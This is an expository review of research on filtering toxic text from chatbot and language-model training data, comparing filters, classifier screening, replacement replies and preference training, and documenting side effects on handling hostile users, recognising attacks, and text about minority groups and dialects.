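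Human judges never rated the four small models for safety or engagingness, but two related experiments suggest that they might have found less improvement than the classifier did. In one, Xu and colleagues kept all the training data and labeled each example by style, so that they could later ask the model for a particular style. Asking for "calm" reduced flagged replies on Reddit from 16.1% to 3.8%. In the provocation test, however, people judged 60.0% of the calm model's replies safe, compared with 62.2% for the same kind of model without a style label. In the other experiment, the researchers trained a large model to avoid gendered words. Its flag rate fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, but the share of its replies that people judged safe under provocation rose only from 55.0% to 55.6%.

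Provocation is a harder test than ordinary Reddit threads, so the classifier may have been accurate on Reddit. But a large drop in flagged responses there does not guarantee a similar drop with hostile users.

The label experiment also raises doubts about whether deletion was needed. Xu and colleagues kept every training example, labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe", and asked the small model for safe replies. The classifier flagged 6.1% of those replies, practically the same as the 5.8% under the pair rule.

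All of these figures combine attacks on identity groups with swearing and personal insults. If 30 of the unfiltered model's 318 flagged replies attacked such a group, the total could fall to 116 without any drop in those attacks. Since most filters are better at recognising profanity than stereotypes, attacks on groups may well have fallen less than the total.

### Larger models and hostile users

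Xu and colleagues compared several larger or better-known models on the same tests and added two tests with human judges. In the first, judges chose whether each model or BlenderBot, the 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model after polite fine-tuning, was more engaging. The second tested safety under provocation. Each model wrote the next reply in 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad a chatbot, and three people judged each reply. The crowdworkers' offensive messages were mostly hate speech about groups, personal attacks, and offensive remarks without profanity, so this test is more relevant to identity-targeted toxicity than the others.

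| Model | Reddit replies flagged | ConvAI2 replies flagged | ConvAI2 F1 | Judges who preferred it to BlenderBot | Safe under provocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 10.0% | 1.8% | 0.182 | – | 55.0% |
| Reddit model before fine-tuning | 19.3% | 8.1% | 0.127 | 39% | 57.2% |
| DialoGPT | 21.4% | 4.4% | 0.114 | 24% | 52.8% |
| DialoGPT, replies of at least 20 tokens | 10.0% | 7.9% | 0.144 | 34% | 61.7% |
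| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 0.071 | 23% | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot fine-tuned with non-sequiturs | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.187 | 46% | 75.6% |
| BlenderBot screened by a safety classifier | – | – | – | 45% | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot screened by a classifier trained on provocations | – | – | – | 47% | 94.4% |

DialoGPT is the only model here whose developers filtered its conversational training data for offensive language. Its Reddit replies hardly ever contain a listed offensive word, while 4.9% of the unfiltered Reddit model's do. But the classifier flagged DialoGPT slightly more often than the unfiltered model, and people judged the two about equally safe under provocation. DialoGPT is also much smaller and was trained on different Reddit data, so these results can't isolate the effect of filtering, but they give no sign that filtering out offensive words also removed hostility.

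Blocking words during generation worked no better. When Xu and colleagues prevented BlenderBot from using listed words, its flag rate on Reddit fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another. The model still produced unsafe replies made entirely of permitted words.

The two DialoGPT rows come from the same trained network. Requiring longer replies halved its flag rate on Reddit and nearly doubled it on ConvAI2, so a setting unrelated to training data had effects as large as those of the filters. GPT-2 looks fairly safe on Reddit, but it had not been trained on conversation and was the least engaging model in the table.

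In the provocation test, the models without special safety measures all scored between 52.8% and 61.7%. The test used only 180 conversations, so most differences within that range could be due to chance. The conversations also came from attempts to provoke versions of BlenderBot, which may have made the test harder for BlenderBot than for the other models. Across all the provocation data the researchers collected, chatbots responded offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of harmless ones.

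Screening with a classifier during the conversation helped far more. If the classifier flags the user's message or the proposed reply, the chatbot changes the subject. This worked better than training BlenderBot to change the subject by itself, even when both used the same classifier (87.2% compared with 75.6%). Judges found neither version significantly less engaging. A pretraining filter would have to compete with these results.

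A classifier doesn't need to be especially subtle when users are openly abusive. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed version of the study, added a test with 180 toxic comments from Wikipedia. People judged at least 97.8% of the screened models' replies safe, compared with 67.8% for plain BlenderBot and 68.3% for DialoGPT. The models trained on non-sequiturs scored between 99.4% and 100%, but a chatbot that always suggested the same harmless topic would also get a perfect score.

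### How a polite test hides evasive replies

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot on non-sequiturs, varying how often these appeared in training. The resulting models show that quality scores on ConvAI2 are poor predictors of behaviour elsewhere.

| Weight of non-sequiturs in training | Reddit replies flagged | Reddit replies that change the subject | ConvAI2 replies that change the subject | ConvAI2 F1 |
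|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.186 |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 0% | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 0.1% | 0.187 |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 0.2% | 0.186 |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.2% | 0.187 |

Xu and colleagues chose the last model for the human tests. It changed the subject in two thirds of Reddit threads, yet had the same F1 as a model that almost never did. Another 2.7-billion-parameter model, which learned non-sequiturs during pretraining as well, changed the subject in 97.2% of Reddit threads but only 0.4% of ConvAI2 chats, and had a slightly lower F1 of 0.173.

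These models apparently learned to recognise the kind of conversation as much as its toxicity. The classifier flags only about 30% of Reddit pairs, so a rate of 97.2% means the model also avoided many harmless discussions.

The engagingness test did not reveal this either. Judges read ordinary friendly chats between people and the chatbots, in which the model from the last row of the table changed the subject 0.0% of the time, so they never saw its main fault. The model scored 46% against BlenderBot's 54%, a difference that was not significant.

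The same weakness affects the comparison of the four small models. ConvAI2 contains hardly any of the language that the filters removed, so filtering can remove all heated conversation from a model's training data without affecting its perplexity on ConvAI2. Perplexity might even improve slightly, because the model no longer has to spread probability over replies that polite strangers don't give. Measuring a loss would require perplexity on harmless replies in heated threads or in conversations about identity, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

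### Why deleting conversations need not hurt quality

The lack of damage to response quality may still be partly real. Even the author rule left about 450 million of the 1.5 billion Reddit examples, three times as many as DialoGPT's developers used. That probably includes enough ordinary conversation to train a small model.

Many training examples are also bad ones. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, tried to make chatbots less dull by deleting replies such as "I don't know", which people give in so many situations that a model learns to use them for everything. They measured this with entropy. For a reply t that appears after various contexts s in the dataset,

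$$H(t) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid t)\,\log_2 p(s \mid t)$$

where p(s | t) is the share of the reply's appearances that follow context s. If a reply appears only after one context, its entropy is 0. If it appears once after each of eight different contexts, its entropy is 3. The filter deletes pairs whose reply has an entropy above a threshold, which was 1 for DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. The researchers call this version of the filter "IDENTITY" because it treats only identical sentences as the same. The name has nothing to do with social identity.

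Deleting 7% of DailyDialog in this way improved 16 of 17 automatic metrics on unfiltered test data. The average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words and became more similar to the human replies. Gains on film dialogue and Twitter were smaller. But Csaky and colleagues used no human judges, and on Twitter, randomly chosen replies scored better than the models' own on some of the metrics.

Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples*. They scored each context-response pair on seven qualities, including whether the reply was specific, fluent, related to the context and consistent with it. They chose how much each quality should count by repeatedly filtering the data with different weights, updating a model and measuring the result. The final filter removed 26% of a set of film and television subtitles and 12% of DailyDialog. Three annotators then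 compared replies from four models, each trained on filtered and unfiltered data, for 100 contexts from each dataset. They preferred the filtered version in 43% to 56% of cases and the unfiltered one in 7% to 15%, and called the rest ties.

Perplexity, however, was higher, and therefore worse, for the filtered version in at least six of the eight comparisons. Shen and colleagues also retested the entropy filter, and models trained on data filtered this way had higher perplexity than the unfiltered model in all eight. One likely reason is that the human replies in the test data are often dull, so a model that has learned to avoid dull replies predicts them less well. If people can prefer a model with worse perplexity, they could also dislike one whose perplexity hasn't changed, so the small Reddit models' steady perplexity is weak evidence that users would have found them equally good.

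A toxicity filter also removes good replies to bigoted remarks, which are rarer and harder to replace than dull replies. Filtering for quality could make this shortage worse, because one of the seven qualities counts against replies that contradict the context, such as Chloe's "that's untrue" in response to Ben's attack on refugees.

### Chatbots fine-tuned on contaminated conversations

Cheruvu and colleagues studied a later stage of training, when a company adapts an existing model to its own product and may collect conversations it can't fully trust. They asked whether filtering these conversations would protect the chatbot. They fine-tuned three models: BART, a small general language model; a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot; and LLaMA-2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter assistant from Meta. The training data mixed polite chats with toxic conversations from existing research datasets, which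 made up between a tenth and a third of the examples.

The experiment used two kinds of toxicity. The "offensive" category covers insults, threats, profanity and hate speech. The "specialised" category covers replies that are harder to recognise as toxic without context: agreement with a toxic remark, biased opinions about a person or group, and failure to notice that a user may be at risk. Biased opinions are the closest to identity-targeted toxicity.

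The filters were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and a custom detector. The custom detector shows a conversation to LLaMA-2-Chat and asks whether it would be safe to write the next turn. It flags the example if "no" gets at least half of the probability split between "yes" and "no". This method uses the model's existing safety training and needs no new labels. It caught 86% of the offensive examples and 83% of the specialised ones, while flagging between 2% and 3% of the harmless ones. Perspective caught 52% of the offensive examples and 56% of the specialised ones, and OpenAI's service caught 55% and 64%.

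The fine-tuned chatbots then replied to 1,000 toxic contexts for each category. The table gives the percentage of replies that a separate classifier labeled toxic.

| Fine-tuning data | BlenderBot, offensive | BART, offensive | LLaMA-2, offensive | BlenderBot, specialised | BART, specialised | LLaMA-2, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.6 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| Contaminated, no filter | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.8 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 59.6 |
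| Filtered by their own detector | 6.5 | 12.6 | 28.2 | 42.6 | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Filtered by OpenAI's service | 9.6 | 15.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 53.0 |
| Filtered by Perspective | 8.3 | 12.5 | 29.0 | 52.5 | 67.7 | 51.7 |

Filtering always reduced toxic replies, but never to the level of a chatbot trained on clean data. With LLaMA-2 and offensive text, the best detector removed 86% of the toxic examples, but this prevented only 54% of the increase in toxic replies. On the specialised category, it removed 83% of the examples and prevented a third of the increase.

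A likely reason is that the polite chats hardly ever include hostile contexts. After filtering, the toxic pairs that the filter missed are nearly the only fine-tuning examples of how to answer a hostile remark, so they can still have a large influence. The detector's overall recall also doesn't reliably predict the result. Perspective missed nearly half of the offensive examples, yet filtering with it gave almost the same rate for LLaMA-2 (29.0%) as filtering with the much more sensitive detector (28.2%). Perhaps Perspective caught the examples that mattered most, but the experiment doesn't test this.

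The true rates may be higher than those in the table because the scoring classifier missed about 40% of toxic replies in its own test. It was trained on the same collections of toxic conversations, which should have helped, but Cheruvu and colleagues had tuned it to avoid false alarms.

In harmless contexts, all the chatbots had toxic response rates close to zero, including those trained on contaminated data. A developer who tested the LLaMA-2 chatbot only on friendly conversations would not have discovered that half of its replies to toxic remarks were toxic.

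### Replacing the toxic replies

Cheruvu and colleagues also tried replacing the replies in flagged examples while keeping the contexts, instead of deleting the examples. In one version, every replacement was the same apology for not knowing what to say. In the other, LLaMA-2-Chat wrote a kind and relevant reply to each context. For BlenderBot and BART, both versions reduced the toxic response rate below that of the chatbots trained on clean data, whichever detector flagged the examples. Unlike deletion, replacement gave the chatbots examples of how to respond to hostility.

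LLaMA-2 needed a further step when the detector was weak. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained it on pairs of replies to the same context, one toxic and one a replacement, using a method called direct preference optimisation. The method adjusts the chatbot π to maximise the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{toxic}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{toxic}} \mid x)}\right)$$

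Here x is the context, and π with the subscript "ref" is a frozen copy of the chatbot made before this step. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.3, controls how closely the chatbot stays to the frozen copy. At the start the chatbot and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the toxic one, σ gives about 0.60. The chatbot learns directly that one reply is worse than the other, whereas deletion only removes the bad example.

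These are LLaMA-2's toxic response rates with each method, in per cent. For comparison, the rates after clean fine-tuning were 8.8% for the offensive category and 13.1% for the specialised one.

| Category and detector | Deletion | Stock apology | Written reply | Stock apology plus preference training | Written reply plus preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, their own detector | 28.2 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
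| Offensive, OpenAI | 38.0 | 7.3 | 27.5 | 2.8 | 15.4 |
| Offensive, Perspective | 29.0 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Specialised, their own detector | 44.1 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Specialised, OpenAI | 53.0 | 14.4 | 19.5 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| Specialised, Perspective | 51.7 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

Even with preference training, the specialised rate was 30.9% when the fine-tuning data had no replacement replies, compared with 3.2% for the full method. The full method takes more computing time. On two graphics processors, fine-tuning with preference training took about two and a half hours, compared with an hour and a quarter for ordinary fine-tuning. Detecting toxic examples and writing replies added more than an hour and a half.

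Cheruvu and colleagues measured response quality with perplexity, Fréchet BERT distance and GRADE. Fréchet BERT distance converts the chatbot's replies and human replies into rows of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the average and spread of the two sets. A lower distance means that the chatbot's replies as a whole resemble the human ones more closely. GRADE scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how well it fits its context, based on how the words in the two are associated. It needs no human reply for comparison, so it doesn't penalise a sensible reply for being unusual.

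For plain deletion, they report minimal loss of quality but publish no scores. For LLaMA-2 in the offensive category, with their own detector, the published scores are:

| Fine-tuning | Perplexity | Fréchet BERT distance | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 4.27 | 0.102 | 0.606 |
| Contaminated data, no filter | 5.31 | 0.098 | 0.606 |
| Written replies | 4.82 | 0.097 | 0.604 |
| Written replies plus preference training | 6.22 | 0.104 | 0.624 |

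Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves quality. The GRADE scores support this, but perplexity rose from 4.27 to 6.22, which means the chatbot gave each token of the human replies about 31% less probability on average. Nobody asked users to compare the models, so it is unclear whether they would notice the difference.

The Fréchet distance and GRADE also hardly distinguish the contaminated chatbot from the clean one. The researchers calculated both on harmless contexts, where the contaminated chatbot behaves well. Like F1 on ConvAI2, these scores therefore don't measure how often a chatbot gives the stock apology to someone raising a difficult subject. That matters because the apology had the lowest toxicity in most of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues had tried the same sentence in 2020. When they trained BlenderBot to use it, only 40% of judges preferred the result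 to the ordinary BlenderBot, a significant loss.

Perspective did especially poorly on biased opinions, catching only 50.5% of them, while OpenAI's service caught 83.7%. After training with stock apologies, LLaMA-2 gave toxic replies in 11.5% of the biased-opinion cases if Perspective had done the flagging and 4.3% if OpenAI's service had. Preference training reduced these rates to 5.3% and 1.5%.

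Cheruvu and colleagues then deliberately weakened their own detector. When it caught only 15% of biased opinions but worked normally on the other two kinds of specialised toxicity, the full method gave an overall toxic response rate of 13.6%, close to the 13.1% of clean training. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates an extremely biased detector. But when the detector caught only 15% of the replies that agree with toxic remarks, the most common kind, the overall rate was 46%. The low rate in the first case may therefore be partly due to biased opinions making up a smaller share of the test, and the overall rate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot still produced.

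## What filtered models lose that ordinary benchmarks miss

The usual tests use polite conversations, so they can miss damage to how a model handles abuse, accounts of discrimination or African American English. Researchers have looked for this damage by testing how models answer hostile users, recognise attacks, and handle text about minority groups or in their dialects. Most of the experiments used general language models from before 2025 that were tiny by current standards, so they are better evidence of the kinds of damage filtering can cause than of how severe it is in today's models.

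### Answering hostile users

If filtering removes every attack on an identity group from a dialogue model's training data, the model has no examples of how to respond to one. When a user makes such an attack, the model may copy the user's tone, or it may agree, because agreement is far more common than objection in friendly conversations about subjects like skiing and dogs.

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often people and models agree with offensive comments. Their dataset, ToxiChat, contains 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They picked half at random and half because a classifier labeled the last comment offensive. They then generated one reply to every thread with DialoGPT and another with GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model with 175 billion parameters. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each comment or reply was offensive, whom it targeted, and whether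 it agreed with the earlier comments.

Reddit users agreed with offensive comments 41.62% of the time and with safe comments only 12.89% of the time. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users rarely reply to an offensive comment unless they share its view.

If the researchers are right, unfiltered Reddit is a poor source of good replies to bigots, because most of the people who could have written one said nothing. They ran a classifier over 5 million more threads and found only about 10,000 replies that clearly disagreed with the comment before them. A filter that checks the context deletes some of these rare objections, but it deletes many more endorsements.

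Crowdworkers found 179 of DialoGPT's replies offensive, and only six of those (3.35%) contained a word or phrase from a list of profanity. The share was 39.59% for GPT-3's offensive replies and 66.47% for those of Reddit users. DialoGPT's blocklist had apparently removed the swearing but left much of the hostility. Reddit users insulted individuals and groups such as women, religious people and LGBTQ people, while the models mostly insulted individuals and women.

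ToxiChat can't show how the blocklist changed DialoGPT's answers, because nobody trained an unfiltered version of the model. GPT-3 can't serve as the comparison, since it is hundreds of times larger and was trained on different text. The crowdworkers also found about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible in context, compared with an eighth of GPT-3's, and a reply that makes no sense may be less likely to offend. An unfiltered DialoGPT might have agreed with offensive comments just as often, or more.

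The closest thing to a matched comparison is a second experiment, in which Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT further on Reddit replies that a classifier had marked as safe. They then gave several models 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment and used classifiers to judge the replies.

| Source of the replies | Offensive | Agree with the offensive comment |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
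| DialoGPT, further trained on safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe replies that take no side | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| BlenderBot | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| Reddit users (in other threads) | 29.8% | 21.0% |

When Baheti and colleagues trained a dialogue model only on safe replies, the number of offensive replies nearly halved, but the number that agreed with the offensive comment rose from 69 to 92. This fits the worry that filtered models politely agree with whatever users say, but the evidence is weak. The stance classifier was poor at detecting agreement, with an F1 of about 0.4. The researchers also trained a version on both safe and offensive replies, with labels, and asked it for safe ones. That version agreed even more often, 22.4% of the time, so the increase may come from extra training on Reddit rather than from leaving out the offensive replies.

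Human judges read replies from some of the models in 250 threads. They rated 13.6% of BlenderBot's replies offensive, the lowest share of any model they judged, but found that 26.0% agreed with the offensive comment, the highest share. BlenderBot also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT (14.4% compared with 7.2%), so polite fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to take either side. The version of DialoGPT trained on replies that take no side agreed in 17.2% of its replies, compared with 21.2% for the original, but this difference of ten replies could be chance.

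Exposure to abuse in training data doesn't by itself teach a model to respond well to it. In the 2020 provocation test by Xu, Ju and colleagues, the unfiltered Reddit model did about as badly as DialoGPT. A developer could fairly argue, then, that a chatbot doesn't need Reddit to learn to be polite. Losing that exposure matters most if the developer then fine-tunes only on friendly chats, without any hostile contexts and suitable replies.

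### Recognising attacks

Language models learn which words are slurs, and which harmless-looking phrases are insults, largely from examples of people using them. Filtering out those examples could make a model less likely to attack a group, but also less able to recognise, and therefore object to, stereotypes and attacks from other people.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested this with general language models of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained one model on C4 after restoring the pages that its word list had removed. They trained others on versions filtered with Perspective at five thresholds, and another on a version filtered with the word list instead.

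To test recognition, the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from three datasets and measured its AUC, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Social Bias Frames contains offensive and harmless posts. ToxiGen focuses on subtle attacks on minorities, such as stereotypes. DynaHate contains messages that people wrote over several rounds to fool a classifier, and the researchers used rounds 3 and 4.

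In the test of how often the models produce toxic text, each model continued openings without any fine-tuning, and Perspective scored the continuations. One measure is the share of harmless openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The other is the average share of toxic continuations for openings about gender, race and religion.

| Filter | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic continuations, identity openings |
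|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 41.8% | 3.9% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 41.9% | 3.9% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 34.8% | 2.4% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 30.0% | 1.8% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 19.8% | 1.2% |
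| Word list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 31.8% | 2.3% |

The strictest filter cut toxic continuations by more than half on both measures, but the AUC on the last round of DynaHate fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The milder filters lowered most test scores by only a point or two. Differences that small may be noise, because two published sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4 differ by up to 1.9 points. Still, nearly all the changes go in the same direction, and the pattern recurred on a second corpus, the Pile, where the strictest filter lowered toxicity recognition by 2.7% on average, compared with 5.2% on C4.

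Performance on ToxiGen hardly changed, which is good news because its attacks resemble those a chatbot is most likely to miss. Perspective may have failed to flag similar text in C4, leaving it in the training data. The fine-tuning examples may also have been enough to teach the model what it had not learned earlier.

The smaller amount of training text probably doesn't explain the whole loss. A model trained without the 8% of the text with the lowest toxicity scores recognised toxicity 1.4% better than the one trained on everything. It also produced 15.6% more toxicity.

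On about 30 question-answering datasets unrelated to toxicity, the filters had smaller effects. The mildest filter raised the average score by 0.2%, and the others lowered it by 0.7% to 2.7%, with the largest loss at the strictest threshold. The researchers think these losses may come from having less training data. Because the datasets test knowledge and reading, they are weak evidence of whether the model has become worse at conversation.

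Less expectedly, the models' output became 7% to 11% more toxic when the researchers filtered for quality by keeping only pages that resembled Wikipedia and books. Books may be part of the reason, because they count as high-quality text but contain more profanity and sex than most web pages. They can't be the whole reason, because removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxicity, by about 10%. The increase is also less certain than it seems. It averages relative changes on three measures, and most of it comes from the identity openings, where the share of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to at most 4.3%. The margins of error on those two figures overlap.

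Other experiments support the link between training on toxic text and recognizing toxicity. DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* built toxicity classifiers on the internal representations of an unfiltered model and a heavily filtered one. The classifier F1 was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the filtered one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed text from the hostile forum 4chan into C4. This made toxicity easier to detect from the model's internal activations, but it also made the model more toxic.

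None of these experiments involved a chatbot that had to notice an insult halfway through a conversation. A chatbot normally gets no labelled examples of the kind of attack it faces, so filtering could harm it more than it harmed the fine-tuned classifiers. A developer can leave openly hostile messages to a separate classifier, as Xu, Ju and colleagues did in 2020, but the chatbot still needs to understand why a remark is hurtful when someone it was aimed at wants to talk about it.

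### Text about minority groups and in their dialects

Toxicity classifiers too often flag harmless mentions of some groups and text in African American English, so filtering leaves fewer examples of both in the training data. The filtered model should then predict such text less accurately, which researchers can measure with perplexity or with loss, the logarithm of perplexity.

The DeepMind researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three versions of it filtered with very strict Perspective thresholds. People rated the models' continuations, with 1 as the best score, and the LAMBADA test measured how well each model used information from earlier in a passage.

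| Filter | Pages kept | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic openings with a toxic continuation | Comprehensible | Consistent with the opening | Grammatical | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 43.9% |
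| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 34.9% |

Filtering out 78% of the pages lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use broad context, from 50.1% to 34.9%. An unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9%. Human ratings of short continuations showed little of this loss. The loss might matter more in a long conversation, because a chatbot has to use what the user said several turns ago.

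The strictest filter raised the loss on the least toxic pages by 0.17, equivalent to a 19% increase in perplexity. On the most toxic pages, it raised the loss by 0.9, which made perplexity about 2.5 times as high. Most of that second increase is intended, but the toxic pages were identified using Perspective, so they include its false positives.

Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised its loss more on the sentences about actresses. It also raised the loss more on sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans. The increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted those best.

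The pattern was similar for dialect, where filtering widened an existing gap. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, so its perplexity was about twice as high on the former.

Filtering did reduce toxicity for this dialect, however. When people rated continuations of tweets in African American English, the average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For white-aligned English it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The difference between the dialects means little because each average comes from only 100 continuations. A speaker of African American English might reasonably accept slightly clumsier replies in exchange for fewer insulting ones.

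Automatic toxicity scores can understate the benefit of filtering. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the continuations Perspective flagged from the unfiltered model, and in 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations containing the word and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear. As real toxicity becomes rarer, false alarms about identity groups make up more of the flagged text, so a developer who keeps filtering until the score reaches zero may remove mostly harmless mentions.

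### How a small loss can hide a large bias

The DeepMind researchers also give a mathematical reason not to trust small differences in loss. They consider a filter on a model's output, which rejects some texts and makes the model try again. Suppose the filter accepts any given text x with a probability of at least ε. If p(x) is the model's original probability of writing the text and q(x) is the probability after filtering, then q(x) is at least ε times p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

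$$-\frac{1}{n}\log q(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\log \varepsilon$$

The last term is the most that the filter can add to the loss per token. If a biased filter accepts only 1% of texts about women, ε is 0.01, and for a text of 100 tokens the term is 0.046. Perplexity would then rise by less than 5%, even though the system would hardly ever write about women. The proof covers only output filters, but the researchers warn that training filters could raise similar problems. A large gap between groups suggests a problem, but a small gap doesn't rule one out.

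### Further training on harmless comments

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger differences between groups. They tested several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Only one changes the training data, by training GPT-2 further on comments that people had labelled as non-toxic. PPLM and GeDi instead steer the model away from toxic words as it generates text.

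The table gives perplexity on tweets. The African American English tweets are same-meaning versions of the harmless white-aligned ones, so those two rows can be compared fairly. The tweets that mention minorities come from a separate search for words such as "gay" and "Muslim".

| Tweets | GPT-2 | After further training | Increase from training | With PPLM | With GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, white-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 2.5 times | 133 | 95 |
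| Harmless, African American English | 193 | 540 | 2.8 times | 425 | 328 |
| Harmless, mentions a minority | 129 | 425 | 3.3 times | 555 | 384 |
| Toxic, white-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 3.2 times | 160 | 202 |

Further training raised the model's perplexity on harmless mentions of minorities by as large a proportion as on toxic tweets, a very bad result for a method meant to separate the two. The extra damage to African American English was much smaller, with perplexity increasing 2.8 times, compared with 2.5 times for white-aligned English. The study's most extreme figure, a perplexity nearly 400 times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, comes from a high GeDi setting, not from filtering.

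Filtering probably accounts for only part of the increase from further training. The comments came from news sites and the test tweets from Twitter, so training on unfiltered comments would probably also have made the tweets harder to predict. Xu, Pathak and colleagues acknowledge this shift but didn't train a second GPT-2 on the unfiltered comments, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from leaving out the toxic ones. They also had no set of tweets about majority groups to compare with those about minorities.

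Crowdworkers compared the modified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. They found every version less fluent than the original except the one with further training. For all the methods, quality was lower when the opening was in African American English, and the continuations tended to go off topic. A chatbot with this fault would give grammatical but off-topic answers, which an ordinary fluency test wouldn't catch.

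One reason to worry less about these results is that the filters were unusually harsh. According to the DeepMind researchers, only 0.6% of C4's pages score 0.5 or more on Perspective, so a developer who used that threshold would remove far less than they did. But the share removed depends heavily on the version of the corpus. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that the same threshold removed 24% of the text, perhaps largely because its version of C4 still contained the pages that the word list normally deletes. A less biased classifier would also help reduce the losses.

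It is uncertain how much of this loss would carry over to a dialogue model. These models continued tweets and web pages, whereas a chatbot has to understand a user's dialect more than write in it. Fine-tuning on conversations could repair some of the damage if those conversations included the affected groups and dialects. The small polite datasets of 2020 probably didn't include enough of either, but current assistants are trained on far more varied conversations after pretraining.

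### Testing a chatbot group by group

A chatbot can treat one group badly and still score well on average. Xu, Pathak and colleagues mention Microsoft's Zo, which would talk about Christianity but not about Islam. To find such differences, a tester has to compare conversations that differ only in the group mentioned.

*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) introduced HolisticBias, a dataset that combines 594 descriptions, such as "Deaf" or "Catholic", with nouns such as "grandmother" and 26 sentence templates to produce about 460,000 sentences. More than two dozen people, including members of some of the groups, helped choose the descriptions. The dataset also includes some invented words, which test how a model responds to descriptions that were not in its training data.

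When told "I'm an autistic dad", BlenderBot 2.0, a successor to BlenderBot, said it was sorry to hear that and asked about hobbies that might help. When the speaker was a left-handed grandma, it replied cheerfully about walking and reading. A toxicity classifier would not flag the condolences, and a judge who saw only that conversation might even think them kind, because the problem is obvious only when the two replies are compared.

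To find such differences automatically, Smith and colleagues ran a classifier that recognises 217 styles of reply, such as "empathetic" or "solemn". Their bias score measures how much the mix of styles varies from one description to another. For BlenderBot 2.0, styles related to sympathy contributed most to the score, followed by envy, curiosity and confusion. DialoGPT had a lower score, which could mean that it treats people more equally, or just that its replies depend less on what people say about themselves.

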